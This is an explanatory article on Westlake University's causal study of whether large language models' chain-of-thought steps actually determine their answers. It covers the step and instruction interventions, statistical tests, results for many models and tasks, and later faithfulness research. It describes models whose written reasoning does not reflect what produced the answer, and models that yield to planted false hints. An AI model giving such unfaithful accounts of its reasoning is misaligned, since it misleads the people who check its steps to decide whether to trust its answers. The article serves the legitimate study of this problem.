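# "How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?": Westlake University's causal study of chain-of-thought

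## What the study asked and how it tested it

A chain of thought (CoT) is the series of reasoning steps that a large language model writes before its final answer. For instance, a model asked to add two six-digit numbers may work through the columns one at a time before stating the sum. CoT became standard for mathematical and logical problems because it often raises accuracy. The steps may produce the answer, or they may only explain an answer that the question and the wording around it alone determined. In either case, the text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually produced the answer.

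Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tried to tell these cases apart by changing either the instruction or the written steps and checking whether the model's accuracy changed too. The five authors, Guangsheng Bao, Hongbo Zhang, Cunxiang Wang, Linyi Yang and Yue Zhang, all worked at Westlake University in China, and the first three also worked at Zhejiang University. Their February 2024 preprint was titled *LLMs with Chain-of-Thought Are Non-Causal Reasoners*. They changed this claim to a question for the version published in January 2025 in the proceedings of COLING, a computational linguistics conference. They also renumbered two of the paper's four main causal structures. "Common cause" changed from type III to type II, and "full connection" from type II to type III. The names stayed the same, so they are safer to use than the numbers.

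### Three variables, four structures

The authors split a model's work on a problem into three variables. The instruction (Z) is the task description, the role assigned to the model ("act as a math teacher"), any worked examples, and the phrasing around the question. The steps (X) are the chain of thought, and the answer (Y) is the final line. The question itself stays fixed throughout, as do the task and the model. (A September 2025 extension, *Correlation or Causation* (2025), adds a fourth variable for the thinking passage that reasoning models produce first.)

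A causal graph is a diagram of variables, with an arrow from one to another wherever the first directly causes the second. If X causes Y, then Y is some function of X plus noise that is independent of X. A confounder is a variable that directly causes two others, which makes those two correlate even if neither affects the other. For example, an instruction might lead a model to write tidier steps and, separately, to answer more accurately. Good steps and right answers would then go together even if the steps had no effect on the answer. Observation alone cannot rule this out, so the experimenter intervenes by changing one variable, holding the rest fixed, and looking for a change downstream.

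Language models generate text from left to right, and each new word can depend on everything before it. The architecture therefore allows a model's answer to depend on the instruction, the reasoning steps, both, or neither. Bao and colleagues distinguish these four possibilities.

| Structure | Arrows | Behaviour the authors attach to it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain (type I) | instruction → steps → answer | Reasoning |
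| Common cause (type II) | instruction → steps; instruction → answer | Explaining |
| Full connection (type III) | instruction → steps → answer; instruction → answer | A mixture of the two |
| Isolation (type IV) | none into the answer | Set aside as an extreme case |

The researchers' ideal is a causal chain, in which the instruction affects the answer only through the reasoning steps. Once the steps are known, the wording of the prompt gives no further information about the answer. If the steps and the answer merely share a common cause, improving the steps cannot improve the answer. In the isolation structure, the answer comes directly from the question or from chance.

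When the steps do not fully determine the answer, one can be correct while the other is wrong, which the authors call a consistency error. In one of their examples, GPT-4 multiplies 858 by 624 and gets all three partial products right (3,432, 17,160 and 514,800), but adds them up to 533,392 instead of 535,392. In another, a logic puzzle, GPT-4 skips a premise that two of its steps need but still picks the correct option.

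The labels "reasoning" and "explaining" imply more than the causal arrows establish. Bao and colleagues describe reasoning as forming a belief about the answer after the steps, and explaining as forming it before them. But their interventions test only whether accuracy depends on the steps and whether it depends on the instruction, not when the model forms its belief. They also test only the two arrows that point to the answer, and assume the one from the instruction to the steps.

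### Changing the steps, changing the instruction

Each test begins with a control condition, which pairs the default instruction with the steps the model wrote under it. The authors score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that the expected value of Y is simply accuracy. The average treatment effect (ATE) of changing the steps is then

ATE = E(Y | Z, do(X)) − E(Y | Z)

where do(X) means that the experimenters set the steps themselves, and Z, the instruction, is the same in both terms. An ATE of −0.45 means that accuracy fell by 45 percentage points. The choice of control matters here. GPT-3.5-Turbo got 67.4% of six-digit additions right in an ordinary run but 78.2% in the control condition, so a comparison with the ordinary run would have mixed two effects.

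The researchers change the steps in two opposite ways. The "golden" CoT is a correct reference solution, which should raise accuracy if the model draws its answer from the steps. It exists for only four of the six tasks: addition, multiplication, GSM8K (school word problems), and ProofWriter, where the model must deduce a conclusion from a short list of facts and rules. The other two, FOLIO (logic problems written by experts) and LogiQA (questions from reasoning exams), have no reference steps. The "random" CoT is the model's own chain with errors added, an idea taken from Tamera Lanham and colleagues' 2023 work on faithfulness. These errors should lower accuracy if the model relies on its steps. In mathematical problems, the researchers replace numbers with new digits. In logical problems, they negate the last third of the assertions, so "Charlie is big" might become "Charlie is not big".

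GPT-4 already answered every addition problem correctly, so the golden steps could not raise its accuracy. Only the corrupted steps could have shown that its answers depended on the reasoning it was given.

For the instruction the formula swaps the two variables:

ATE = E(Y | X, do(Z)) − E(Y | X)

Two interventions keep the reasoning steps the same and change the instruction. The first rewords it. The researchers had GPT-4 write a list of paraphrases of each task's default instruction, then drew one at random for every question. Some paraphrases gave the model another role, such as a chef or a detective. (The preprint's version of this test changed only the role.) The second intervention adds a false hint, such as "I think the correct answer is ...", followed by a wrong option or by the right number with one digit altered. If the problem is 625,126 + 542,611 and the correct answer is 1,167,737,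 the hint might be 1,167,537. The false-hint method comes from Miles Turpin and colleagues, who used it in 2023 to draw out unfaithful explanations.

The hint is a much harsher test than the rewording. Addressing a model as a chef has no bearing on a sum, but a hint makes a claim about the answer, and a model trained to be agreeable might go along with it. If either one changes accuracy enough, it produces the same arrow from instruction to answer. The authors run both tests with the model's own steps held constant and, where golden steps exist, again with those.

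### When a difference counts

Almost any change of prompt shifts accuracy slightly, so Bao and colleagues use McNemar's test to decide which differences to take seriously. The test compares answers to the same questions before and after an intervention, counting only those that flip between right and wrong. If the intervention had no effect, about as many answers should flip from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, and the p-value is the probability of an imbalance at least that large arising by chance. The researchers require p to be below 0.01, which corresponds to a statistic above roughly 6.6.

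The numbers in the following table are invented, for two imaginary experiments with 500 questions each.

| Invented outcomes | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 350 | 275 |
| Right in control, wrong after the change | 10 | 85 |
| Wrong in control, right after the change | 40 | 115 |
| Wrong both times | 100 | 25 |
| ATE | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| McNemar statistic | 900 / 50 = 18 | 900 / 200 = 4.5 |
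| p-value | about 0.00002 | about 0.03 |

Accuracy rises from 72% to 78% in both A and B. In A, most of the changed outcomes go from wrong to right, and the effect passes the test. In B, four times as many questions change outcome, but the changes go in both directions and the effect fails. This is slightly awkward for a study of causes, because an intervention that changes many answers in both directions plainly affects them, yet the test can still come out negative. The test also doesn't detect a change from one wrong answer to another.

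With the tests done, the classification is mechanical. An arrow from the steps alone gives a causal chain, an arrow from the instruction alone a common cause, both arrows a full connection, and neither isolation. The authors' tables imply that a single significant intervention is enough to draw an arrow. GPT-4 on GSM8K shows how generous this is: golden steps raised its accuracy by 5.2 points, which was significant, and corrupted steps lowered it by 1.6 points, which was not. The steps get their arrow anyway. Nor does the effect have to run in the expected direction. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, did 12.6 points *worse* at addition when it had the correct steps to work from, and that too counts as evidence that the steps cause the answer. (In a sense they do, though hardly in the sense of an ideal reasoner.)

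The number of tests that can produce an arrow from instruction to answer also varies between tasks. There are four on each of the four tasks with golden steps, and two on FOLIO and LogiQA. If there were no real effect and the tests were independent, four tests at the 1% level would produce a false arrow about 4% of the time, which is tolerable. Sample size is a bigger concern, because FOLIO supplied only 204 questions and ProofWriter 600. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, a false hint lowered the score by 1.7 points on ProofWriter and 2.5 points on FOLIO, but only the smaller drop was statistically significant. A missing arrow therefore means only that the tests detected no effect. This weakens the evidence for any causal chain, which requires that there be no arrow between instruction and answer.

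### The human in the title

Bao and colleagues used the causal chain to represent human reasoning and did not test people. They write that psychology studies suggest rational humans follow such a chain when they solve complex problems. They cite Denise Cummins (1995), Mary Hegarty (2004) on how people simulate machines in their heads, and Steven Sloman and David Lagnado (2015) on causality in thought.

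The Cummins paper is an odd choice of support. *Naive theories and causal deduction* (1995) reports that two considerations swayed people's deductive conclusions about causes: whether the effect could have had another cause, and whether something could have prevented it, such as a flat battery when someone turns the key. In the first experiment, these considerations influenced people's judgements more strongly than the logical form of the argument did. That may well be sensible, but it shows background knowledge shaping the conclusion, and it is weak evidence on whether the steps a person would write down determine the answer.

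There is also well-known evidence that people are poor at identifying the causes of their own judgements. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which people failed to report something that had demonstrably influenced them. In one, by Bem and McConnell, participants wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had chosen freely to do so shifted towards the view they had defended, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported that their opinion had been the same all along. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining their responses often name a plausible cause without consulting any memory of the process. This looks much like the "explaining" that Bao and colleagues treat as a departure from human reasoning.

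The parallel is limited because Nisbett and Wilson dealt largely with reports that people give afterwards, while a chain of thought comes before the answer and is available for the model to use. Later work also found introspection to be more accurate. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies with 1,144 participants. In the main task, people made 100 choices between, for example, rental homes that differed in nine respects, and then reported how much each respect had counted. The average correlation between these reports and the weights the researchers estimated from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in one about films. The participants also did better than outside observers who had seen all the same choices. This suggests that people sometimes know quite well what influenced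 their choices, but it is unclear how often this holds for hard logic problems, which are not much like choosing a home.

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) later compared people and models directly. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short questions about everyday causes and found that irrelevant details led both into errors. Asked what happens to coffee on the table when someone turns on the stove, 79% of people correctly chose "colder" over "warmer". When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% did. Inattention does not explain such errors, because participants in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, and even wrote justifications for the wrong answer. Studdiford and Lupyan compared answers and did not test whether anyone's stated steps caused them, so they cannot tell which of the four structures fits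 people. The results do make it hard to assume that human answers depend only on the logic of a problem. They also show that reasoning well differs from reasoning like a person. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, while people averaged 71%, and this higher accuracy made the models' answers match the human pattern less closely.

The causal chain is therefore better understood as a standard for written arguments than as a finding about people. The standard is reasonable because someone who checks a model's steps to decide whether to trust its answer needs the answer to depend on those steps, whatever humans do. To find out how likely models are to mimic human reasoning, researchers would have to run the same interventions on people, giving them worked solutions with changed digits or a confident wrong hint, and count how many answers change.

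## Results for four models on six tasks

Bao and colleagues tested four chat models: Meta's Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B, which have 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. All four date from 2023, and far stronger models have since replaced them. Addition, Multiplication and GSM8K had 500 questions each, ProofWriter and LogiQA had 600 each, and FOLIO had 204. Addition used six-digit numbers, Multiplication used three-digit numbers, and each ProofWriter conclusion took five steps of deduction.

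### Three cases from GPT-3.5-Turbo

The table gives GPT-3.5-Turbo's percentage accuracy on three of the tasks. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the control with the same steps or the same instruction.

| Steps | Instruction | Addition | GSM8K | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Default (control) | 78.2 | 74.2 | 52.0 |
| Golden | Default | 76.8 | 100.0* | 77.7* |
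| Corrupted | Default | 76.4 | 1.8* | 42.7* |
| Own | Reworded | 53.2* | 74.2 | 51.7 |
| Own | False hint | 22.8* | 74.6 | 50.3* |
| Golden | Reworded | 51.0* | 100.0 | 61.2* |
| Golden | False hint | 19.8* | 100.0 | 65.0* |
| Structure | | Common cause | Causal chain | Full connection |

On the Addition task, the content of the steps had almost no effect on accuracy. Wrong digits lowered it by 1.8 points, and correct column sums did not raise it. But a false hint cut the number of right answers from 391 out of 500 to 114, and even a harmless rewording of the instruction lowered accuracy by 25 points. The causal graph therefore has an arrow to the answer from the instruction but not from the steps, which makes this a common cause structure.

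GPT-3.5-Turbo added more accurately without chain-of-thought. It got 96.2% of sums right when asked for the answer alone, but 67.4% when it worked through the columns first. With nine-digit numbers, the gap grew to 95.8% against 37.2%. Bao and colleagues suggest this is because training data usually gives sums with their answers and seldom spells out the columns, except in elementary textbooks. The model made basic mistakes when it did write out the columns. Adding 625,126 and 542,611, it wrote the hundreds digits as 5 and 6 instead of 1 and 6, then calculated 2 + 4 + 1 as 5 in the thousands column.

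In an ordinary run, GPT-3.5-Turbo produced both correct steps and a correct answer on only 2.6% of the sums, so corrupting its steps mostly meant adding errors to work that was already wrong. The golden steps are the better test here, and they also showed that correctness made no difference. But asking for steps lowered the model's score by 29 points, so writing them out may well have affected the answer in a way that neither intervention captures. The drop may instead be due to wording, because the two prompts differ and the model was very sensitive to wording on this task.

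GSM8K gave the opposite result. Correct steps raised the number of right answers from 371 to all 500, and corrupted steps cut it to nine. Neither the rewording nor the hint had a significant effect. The model got only 30.0% of these word problems right when it had to answer directly, so it needed its steps.

On ProofWriter, both the reasoning steps and the instruction affected accuracy. Golden steps raised it by 25.7 points, and corrupted steps lowered it by 9.3. Changing the instruction had little effect when the model used its own steps, but with golden steps, rewording it lowered accuracy by 17.0 points and adding a false hint lowered it by 13.2. (The control for those two tests scored 78.2%, slightly more than the first run with golden steps.) Oddly, the neutral paraphrase did more harm than the wrong answer offered as a hint, and the paper does not explain why. The instruction may have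 mattered more with golden steps partly because the model then had more right answers to lose.

### The 24 pairs

Four models and six tasks make 24 pairs, which the tests sorted as follows.

| Model | Addition | Multiplication | GSM8K | ProofWriter | FOLIO | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Common cause | Isolation | Full connection | Full connection | Common cause | Common cause |
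| Llama 2 70B | Full connection | Full connection | Full connection | Full connection | Isolation | Isolation |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Common cause | Full connection | Causal chain | Full connection | Causal chain | Full connection |
| GPT-4 | Common cause | Causal chain | Causal chain | Full connection | Isolation | Isolation |

Full connection is the most common structure, appearing in ten of the 24 model-task pairs. Common cause and isolation appear in five each, and the ideal causal chain appears in four, all with OpenAI's models. The reasoning steps affected the answer in 14 pairs, and the instruction affected it in 15. ProofWriter is the only task on which all four models have the same structure.

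Bao and colleagues caution that the types are "not strictly defined" and hold only in the sense of statistical significance. The caveat matters because model-task pairs with the same label can behave very differently. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 both count as causal chains on GSM8K, but corrupted steps lowered accuracy by 72.4 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1.6 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5-Turbo also has a full connection on both Multiplication and LogiQA. On Multiplication, corrupted steps lowered its accuracy from 45.4% to zero, the largest drop possible, and only one of the four instruction tests, a false hint alongside golden steps, showed an effect. On LogiQA, corrupted steps lowered its accuracy by 4.0 points and the false hint lowered it by 4.7.

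### Where the tests were weak

All five isolation results have a more mundane possible explanation, even though isolation seems to mean that neither the steps nor the instruction matter.

Four of the five come from FOLIO and LogiQA, which have no golden steps and so face only half as many tests. Among the 16 pairs with the full set of tests, nine are full connections and one is isolated. Among the eight with the reduced set, one is a full connection and four are isolated. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the number of tests may not account for the whole contrast, but it clearly affects the labels. Llama 2 70B shows how. On GSM8K, neither corrupted steps nor a false hint alongside its own steps had a significant effect, just as on FOLIO and LogiQA. The golden steps then raised its accuracy by 35.6 points, and a hint given with them lowered it by 22.4, so GSM8K became a full connection.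 (When *Correlation or Causation* later sorted the same models without golden steps, GPT-4 on GSM8K moved from causal chain to isolation.)

The fifth case is Llama 2 7B on Multiplication, where the model initially got one answer in 500 right. Bad steps and false hints could hardly lower a score of 0.2%, and the golden steps raised it only to 1.2%. These results show that the model could not multiply, but they show very little about what its answers depended on. Llama 2 70B started at 1.6%, and only the golden steps showed any dependence, by raising its score to 19.6%. GPT-4 had the reverse problem on Addition, where the golden steps could not raise its perfect score.

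FOLIO's small sample also makes effects harder to detect. Corrupted steps lowered GPT-4's accuracy on FOLIO by 4.9 points, which was not statistically significant, while a drop of 4.0 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo on LogiQA was. On 204 questions, 4.9 points is a net loss of ten answers. By McNemar's formula, that loss is significant at the 1% level only if no more than 14 answers changed in both directions combined. With 600 questions, the same percentage would be a net loss of about 29 answers, which would be significant even if about 125 had changed. GPT-4's isolation on FOLIO may therefore be due only to the small sample. Sample size does not explain its result on LogiQA, where it lost only 0.2 points.

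The tests don't detect changes from one wrong answer to another, which could matter a good deal on LogiQA, where GPT-3.5-Turbo got only 48% of the four-option questions right in the control condition. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, counted every change of answer instead. They cut a model's reasoning short, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. Reasoning barely raised their 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy on LogiQA, from 42% to 43%, but these changes to the reasoning altered its answers more on LogiQA than on all but one of the eight tasks they tried. An effect like that could easily be missing from Bao and colleagues' figures.

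### Do the structures predict inconsistent answers?

The practical reason to sort models by causal structure is that the structure should predict how often a model's reasoning steps and answer disagree. Bao and colleagues expect a causal chain to be consistent, and think common cause and full connection may produce consistency errors.

For the arithmetic tasks, the researchers had GPT-3.5-Turbo convert each chain of thought into equations, then compared these with the reference equations. For the other tasks, they judged 200 randomly chosen chains by hand. The results for some of the model-task pairs are below.

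| Model and task | Structure | Consistency errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Addition | Common cause | 74.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Addition | Common cause | 64.8% |
| GPT-4, Multiplication | Causal chain | 17.8% |
| GPT-4, FOLIO | Isolation | 7.0% |
| GPT-4, ProofWriter | Full connection | 6.0% |
| GPT-4, LogiQA | Isolation | 1.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, GSM8K | Causal chain | 0% |

The two extreme cases fit the theory well. On Addition, where the steps did not affect the answer, GPT-4 was right 99.8% of the time, so nearly all of its consistency errors must be right answers after wrong steps. On GSM8K, where both models showed a causal chain, there were no consistency errors.

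The middle of the table doesn't fit the pattern. GPT-4 made about three times as many errors on Multiplication, where it had a causal chain, as on ProofWriter, where it had a full connection. An arrow from the steps to the answer means that the steps influence the answer, but the model can still make mistakes in between. In Multiplication, the steps give the partial products, which the model then has to add. Its answer can depend entirely on those products and still be wrong because it added them incorrectly, as GPT-4 did with 858 × 624.

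GPT-3.5-Turbo on FOLIO is also classed as a causal chain, though its results fit that label poorly. It answered 57.4% of all 204 questions correctly, but only 45.5% of the 200 chains of thought checked had both correct steps and a correct answer. More than a tenth of its answers must therefore have been right despite faulty steps.

The isolation pairs are the hardest to reconcile with the claim, and the paper's main comparison of structures and errors leaves them out. If GPT-4's answers on LogiQA had nothing to do with its steps, one might expect the two to disagree fairly often, but they disagreed in only 1% of cases. The isolation label may be wrong, for the reasons above. Or GPT-4 may have been able to tell the answer from the question and then written an argument to match, in which case the agreement doesn't show that the steps affected the answer. Either way, the structure does not predict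 the error rate. The figures support a narrower claim, that errors were very common on Addition, which both GPT models did well without steps but wrote the steps for badly.

### Does a larger model help?

Bao and colleagues drew different conclusions about model size from the same tally in the preprint and the final COLING paper. In the preprint, they described a "ladder" of causal structures, in which larger models generally came closer to the causal chain and their answers were less often disconnected from their steps. They noted that GPT-4 did not fit this pattern on FOLIO and LogiQA. In the COLING abstract, they instead reported, "to our surprise", that enlarging the model is not enough to strengthen the causal structure.

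Both readings have some support. The steps affected the answer on two of the six tasks for Llama 2 7B, four for Llama 2 70B, five for GPT-3.5-Turbo and three for GPT-4, so the count rises across the first three models and then falls. Neither Llama model had any causal chains, while each OpenAI model had two. But OpenAI did not publish the size of its two models, which also differ from Llama 2 in their training, so only the two Llama models allow a fairly clean comparison of size. In Addition and Multiplication, an effect of the steps on the answer was found for the larger Llama model but not the smaller. In Addition, corrupted steps lowered the larger model's accuracy by 6.2 points, as one would expect, but correct steps lowered it by about twice as much. In Multiplication, the smaller model was too weak to test. There was a clearer improvement in resisting false hints, which lowered Llama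 2 7B's accuracy by 32.4 points on FOLIO and 10.0 on LogiQA but did not lower Llama 2 70B's on either. Four models are too few to show either that results improve steadily with size or that size cannot help.

GPT-4's answers depended on its steps in the three tasks where writing them out raised its accuracy substantially: Multiplication (from 48.8% to 81.6%), GSM8K (from 49.6% to 94.6%) and ProofWriter (from 55.2% to 70.8%). On Addition, FOLIO and LogiQA, it did about as well without them, and the tests found no dependence. This suggests that size itself may not explain whether a model's answers depend on its steps. A stronger model can solve more problems without writing out steps, and its steps then matter less.

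Lanham and colleagues found much the same in 2023: as models grew, their reasoning became less faithful on most of the tasks, and on addition it was less faithful when the sums were easier. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) suggests a similar pattern in newer models. It tested DeepSeek-R1 models of several sizes with probes, small classifiers that try to predict a model's eventual answer from its internal activity. On exam questions, probes applied at the very start of the reasoning generally identified the answer more accurately in larger models, although the 7B, 14B and 32B versions differed little.

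The trend reverses when the model cannot do the task without written steps. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) asked 25 open models to track four letters as they swapped places between boxes. After each swap, the model wrote down where every letter was. Xin replaced one of these lines with a wrong arrangement and checked whether the model continued from the error and gave the answer it implied. Without written steps, every model capable of the task performed at chance (about one correct answer in 24) once there were four or more swaps. With written steps, the smallest Qwen3 models (0.6 billion parameters) followed the altered line 16–18% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter models did so 97–100% of the time.

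Much of that rise reflects competence, since a model that loses track of the letters cannot follow an altered line either. Across the 25 models, reliance on the steps had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy in writing them. But when Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps were right up to the change, larger models still relied on them more. This is better evidence on size than the 24 pairs, because the Qwen3 models come from one family and the correct state after every swap is known. It covers one artificial task and models of up to 14 billion parameters, so it does not show at what size a model might begin to track the swaps without writing them down.

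In reasoning models, size seems to affect faithfulness less than other differences do. *Lie to Me* (2026) used a version of Claude Sonnet to judge how faithful the written reasoning of 12 models was, and the number of active parameters explained only 7% of the variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters each, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

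## How prompt examples and training changed the results

Few of the 24 pairs were causal chains, so in their preprint Bao and colleagues tested whether worked examples in the prompt or further training could bring a model closer to one. They kept both experiments in the COLING paper, with the harsher rewording test. The 2025 extension, *Correlation or Causation*, added reasoning models and changed how the effects are scored.

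### Worked examples in the prompt

The researchers put two, four or eight randomly chosen worked examples in GPT-3.5-Turbo's prompt and repeated the interventions. They averaged the size of the accuracy changes over tasks and tests, ignoring whether accuracy rose or fell.

| Examples | Effect of steps | Effect of instruction | Causal chains (of 6) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.208 | 0.122 | 2 | 57.2% |
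| 2 | 0.251 | 0.059 | 2 | 59.8% |
| 4 | 0.227 | 0.049 | 1 | 58.0% |
| 8 | 0.229 | 0.065 | 2 | 59.2% |

In the COLING abstract, Bao and colleagues conclude from these averages that examples strengthen the causal structure. They had described the effect more cautiously in the preprint, as notable but without clear patterns.

The instruction's average effect fell with two examples only because of Addition, where a false hint lowered the model's score by 55.4 points without examples and 11.2 with two. The other five tasks together contributed slightly more to the average with two examples than with none. On ProofWriter, the drop caused by a false hint grew from 1.7 points without examples to 10.7 with two when the model used its own steps, and from 13.2 to 36.2 when it was given golden steps.

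FOLIO stopped being a causal chain for the same reason. With two examples, corrupting its steps lowered accuracy by 26.5 points, up from 9.3, but the false hint's effect also grew from 2.5 points to 8.8 and became significant. LogiQA became a causal chain because the hint now lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point. Although LogiQA gained the ideal label, it depended on its steps much less than FOLIO did, and corrupting them lowered accuracy by just 4.3 points.

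The rise in the effect of the steps is partly real. On ProofWriter and FOLIO, the starting accuracy hardly changed, and corrupted steps lowered accuracy much more than before. On Multiplication, corrupted steps reduced accuracy to zero with or without examples, so the effect grew from 45.4 to 63.4 points only because the examples had raised the starting accuracy. Addition also raised the average, even though correct steps lowered accuracy by 12.8 points and wrong digits raised it by 6.2 with two examples in the prompt. Without Addition, the average effect of the steps would have risen from 0.257 to 0.285, a gain about two thirds as large as the one reported.

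### Fine-tuning and preference training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on instructions paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains it to give responses that people prefer. Bao and colleagues tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method closely related to RLHF that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They compared three versions of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters: the base model, an SFT version, and a DPO version built on the SFT one. The base model could not follow instructions reliably, so the prompts for all three included four worked examples.

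| Mistral-7B | Effect of steps | Effect of instruction | Causal chains (of 6) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.204 | 0.111 | 1 | 31.3% |
| SFT | 0.179 | 0.156 | 0 | 30.0% |
| DPO | 0.138 | 0.066 | 1 | 27.5% |

The COLING abstract reports that both SFT and DPO weaken the causal structure. That fits SFT, which made the answers depend less on the steps and more on the instruction. DPO weakened both links. It cut the instruction's effect by more than half compared with the SFT model, to below the base model's level, which is a move towards the ideal. The preprint had emphasised that SFT strengthened the link from instruction to answer and that preference training weakened it again. It had described the changes in the link from steps to answer as not significant.

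SFT mainly increased sensitivity to wording. With the model's own steps held fixed, the average effect of rewording the instruction rose from 0.043 to 0.119, while the effect of a false hint fell from 0.096 to 0.064. On LogiQA, rewording lowered the base model's score by 0.2 points and the SFT model's by 29.5. Roles such as chef or detective may affect a model more strongly once it has been trained to follow instructions.

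The steps' effect shrank along with accuracy, so the two changes are hard to separate. On Multiplication, the three versions started at 17.6%, 5.2% and 1.0%, so corrupted steps could lower the DPO model's accuracy by at most one point. The DPO model's only causal chain is on this task, where it got five of 500 products right and golden steps added another 24. On ProofWriter, it scored 31.0%, about what guessing among the three options would achieve, and corrupted steps made no difference. With results from only one family of models, it's unclear whether DPO loosened the link between steps and answers or left a small model worse at the tasks.

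### A relative measure of effects

*Correlation or Causation* tries to fix this problem. Zhizhang Fu and Guangsheng Bao are its joint first authors, and Hongbo Zhang and Yue Zhang also return from the original team. (The September 2025 preprint carries the page header of *IEEE/ACM Transactions on Audio, Speech, and Language Processing*, with the volume number left blank.) Its new measure is the relative average treatment effect:

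R-ATE = ATE / largest possible ATE

The extension uses only interventions meant to lower accuracy, so the largest possible effect is the model's starting accuracy. R-ATE expresses the ATE as a percentage of that maximum. If one model falls from 90% to zero and another from 70% to zero, their ATEs differ, but both have an R-ATE of 100% because both lost all their accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 99.0% to 65.2% on Multiplication when its steps were corrupted, an R-ATE of 34.1%.

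R-ATE works well for GPT-3.5-Turbo on Multiplication, where the effect of corrupted steps is 100% with either no examples or two, but it is unreliable when a model can barely do the task. Mistral's base model got one addition problem right out of 500. A false hint made it get that one wrong, so the instruction's R-ATE on Addition is 100%. The DPO model got none right, and its R-ATE is zero. The paper reports that preference training lowered the instruction's average effect from 36.9% in the base model to 19.7% in the DPO model, and attributes this to the human preference for separating answers from irrelevant instructions. But nearly all of that drop comes from the one addition problem, since the averages without Addition are 24.3% and 23.7%.

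### The same data under new rules

The extension also drops the golden steps and the reworded instructions. It now draws an arrow from the steps only if corrupted steps lower accuracy, and from the instruction only if a false hint, given alongside the model's own reasoning, lowers accuracy. Increases in accuracy count as zero. This removes odd results, such as wrong digits improving a model's addition, but it also reclassifies seven of the original 24 pairs without any new experiment.

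| Model and task | Original label | Label in the extension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | Causal chain | Isolation |
| GPT-4, ProofWriter | Full connection | Causal chain |
| Llama 2 70B, Addition | Full connection | Causal chain |
| Llama 2 70B, ProofWriter | Full connection | Causal chain |
| Llama 2 70B, Multiplication | Full connection | Isolation |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | Full connection | Isolation |
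| Llama 2 7B, ProofWriter | Full connection | Common cause |

Without the tests that used golden steps, GPT-4 lost its causal chain on GSM8K, where only those steps had shown a significant effect. It gained one on ProofWriter, where the false hint had done significant damage only alongside golden steps. Full connections fell from ten to four, isolation rose from five cases to eight, and causal chains rose from four to six.

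Llama 2 70B changed the most, going from no causal chains to two, as many as GPT-4. One of the two is on ProofWriter, where corrupted steps lowered its accuracy from 52.5% to 50%. In the dropped tests, a false hint alongside golden steps had lowered its accuracy by 20.8 points on ProofWriter and 30.4 points on Addition.

The new rules also change the findings about examples and training. GPT-3.5-Turbo's causal chains now increase from two to three when the prompt includes two examples, whereas the original scoring showed no increase. The added chain is for Multiplication, where false hints raised accuracy by 6.6 points, which the original rules counted as an effect of the instruction. Mistral-7B now has three causal chains as a base model, none after SFT and one after DPO. Fine-tuning therefore looks more destructive than it did under the original rules, which found only one causal chain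 in the base model.

### Reasoning models

For reasoning models, the extension also tests the thinking passage that comes before the visible steps, by corrupting part of it while holding the instruction and the visible steps fixed. To keep the four types comparable, it counts a significant effect of either the thinking or the visible steps as an effect of "the steps". So a model could in principle be classed as a causal chain even if the visible steps had no effect on its answer.

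The researchers tested five reasoning models on six tasks each, replacing GSM8K with MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. They found causal chains in 63% of cases, compared with 30% for five ordinary models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, each had causal chains in five of the six tasks (83%). Both developed much of their reasoning ability through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct. Developers made the other three by distillation, training smaller models to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Each of these had causal chains in three of the six tasks (50%).

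The gap between 30% and 63% overstates the effect of reasoning training, because four of the five ordinary models are the 2023 models. The fifth, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scored 50%, the same as the distilled models. The tasks also differ. The extension replaces GSM8K with MATH500, and it describes its addition task as nine-digit sums but reuses GPT-4's results on six-digit sums.

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy under each intervention, in percent, was as follows. An asterisk marks a significant change.

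| Task | Control | Corrupted thinking | Corrupted steps | False hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99.6 | 99.4 | 27.8* | 97.8* |
| Multiplication | 99.0 | 98.8 | 65.2* | 98.2 |
| MATH500 | 96.2 | 95.6 | 85.8* | 96.0 |
| ProofWriter | 89.3 | 88.7 | 79.3* | 88.7 |
| FOLIO | 79.9 | 78.4 | 63.7* | 79.4 |
| LogiQA | 80.7 | 80.6 | 74.0* | 81.2 |

The false hints that had cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's Addition score by more than half had almost no effect here. DeepSeek-R1's one full connection, also on Addition, comes from a net loss of nine correct answers out of 500.

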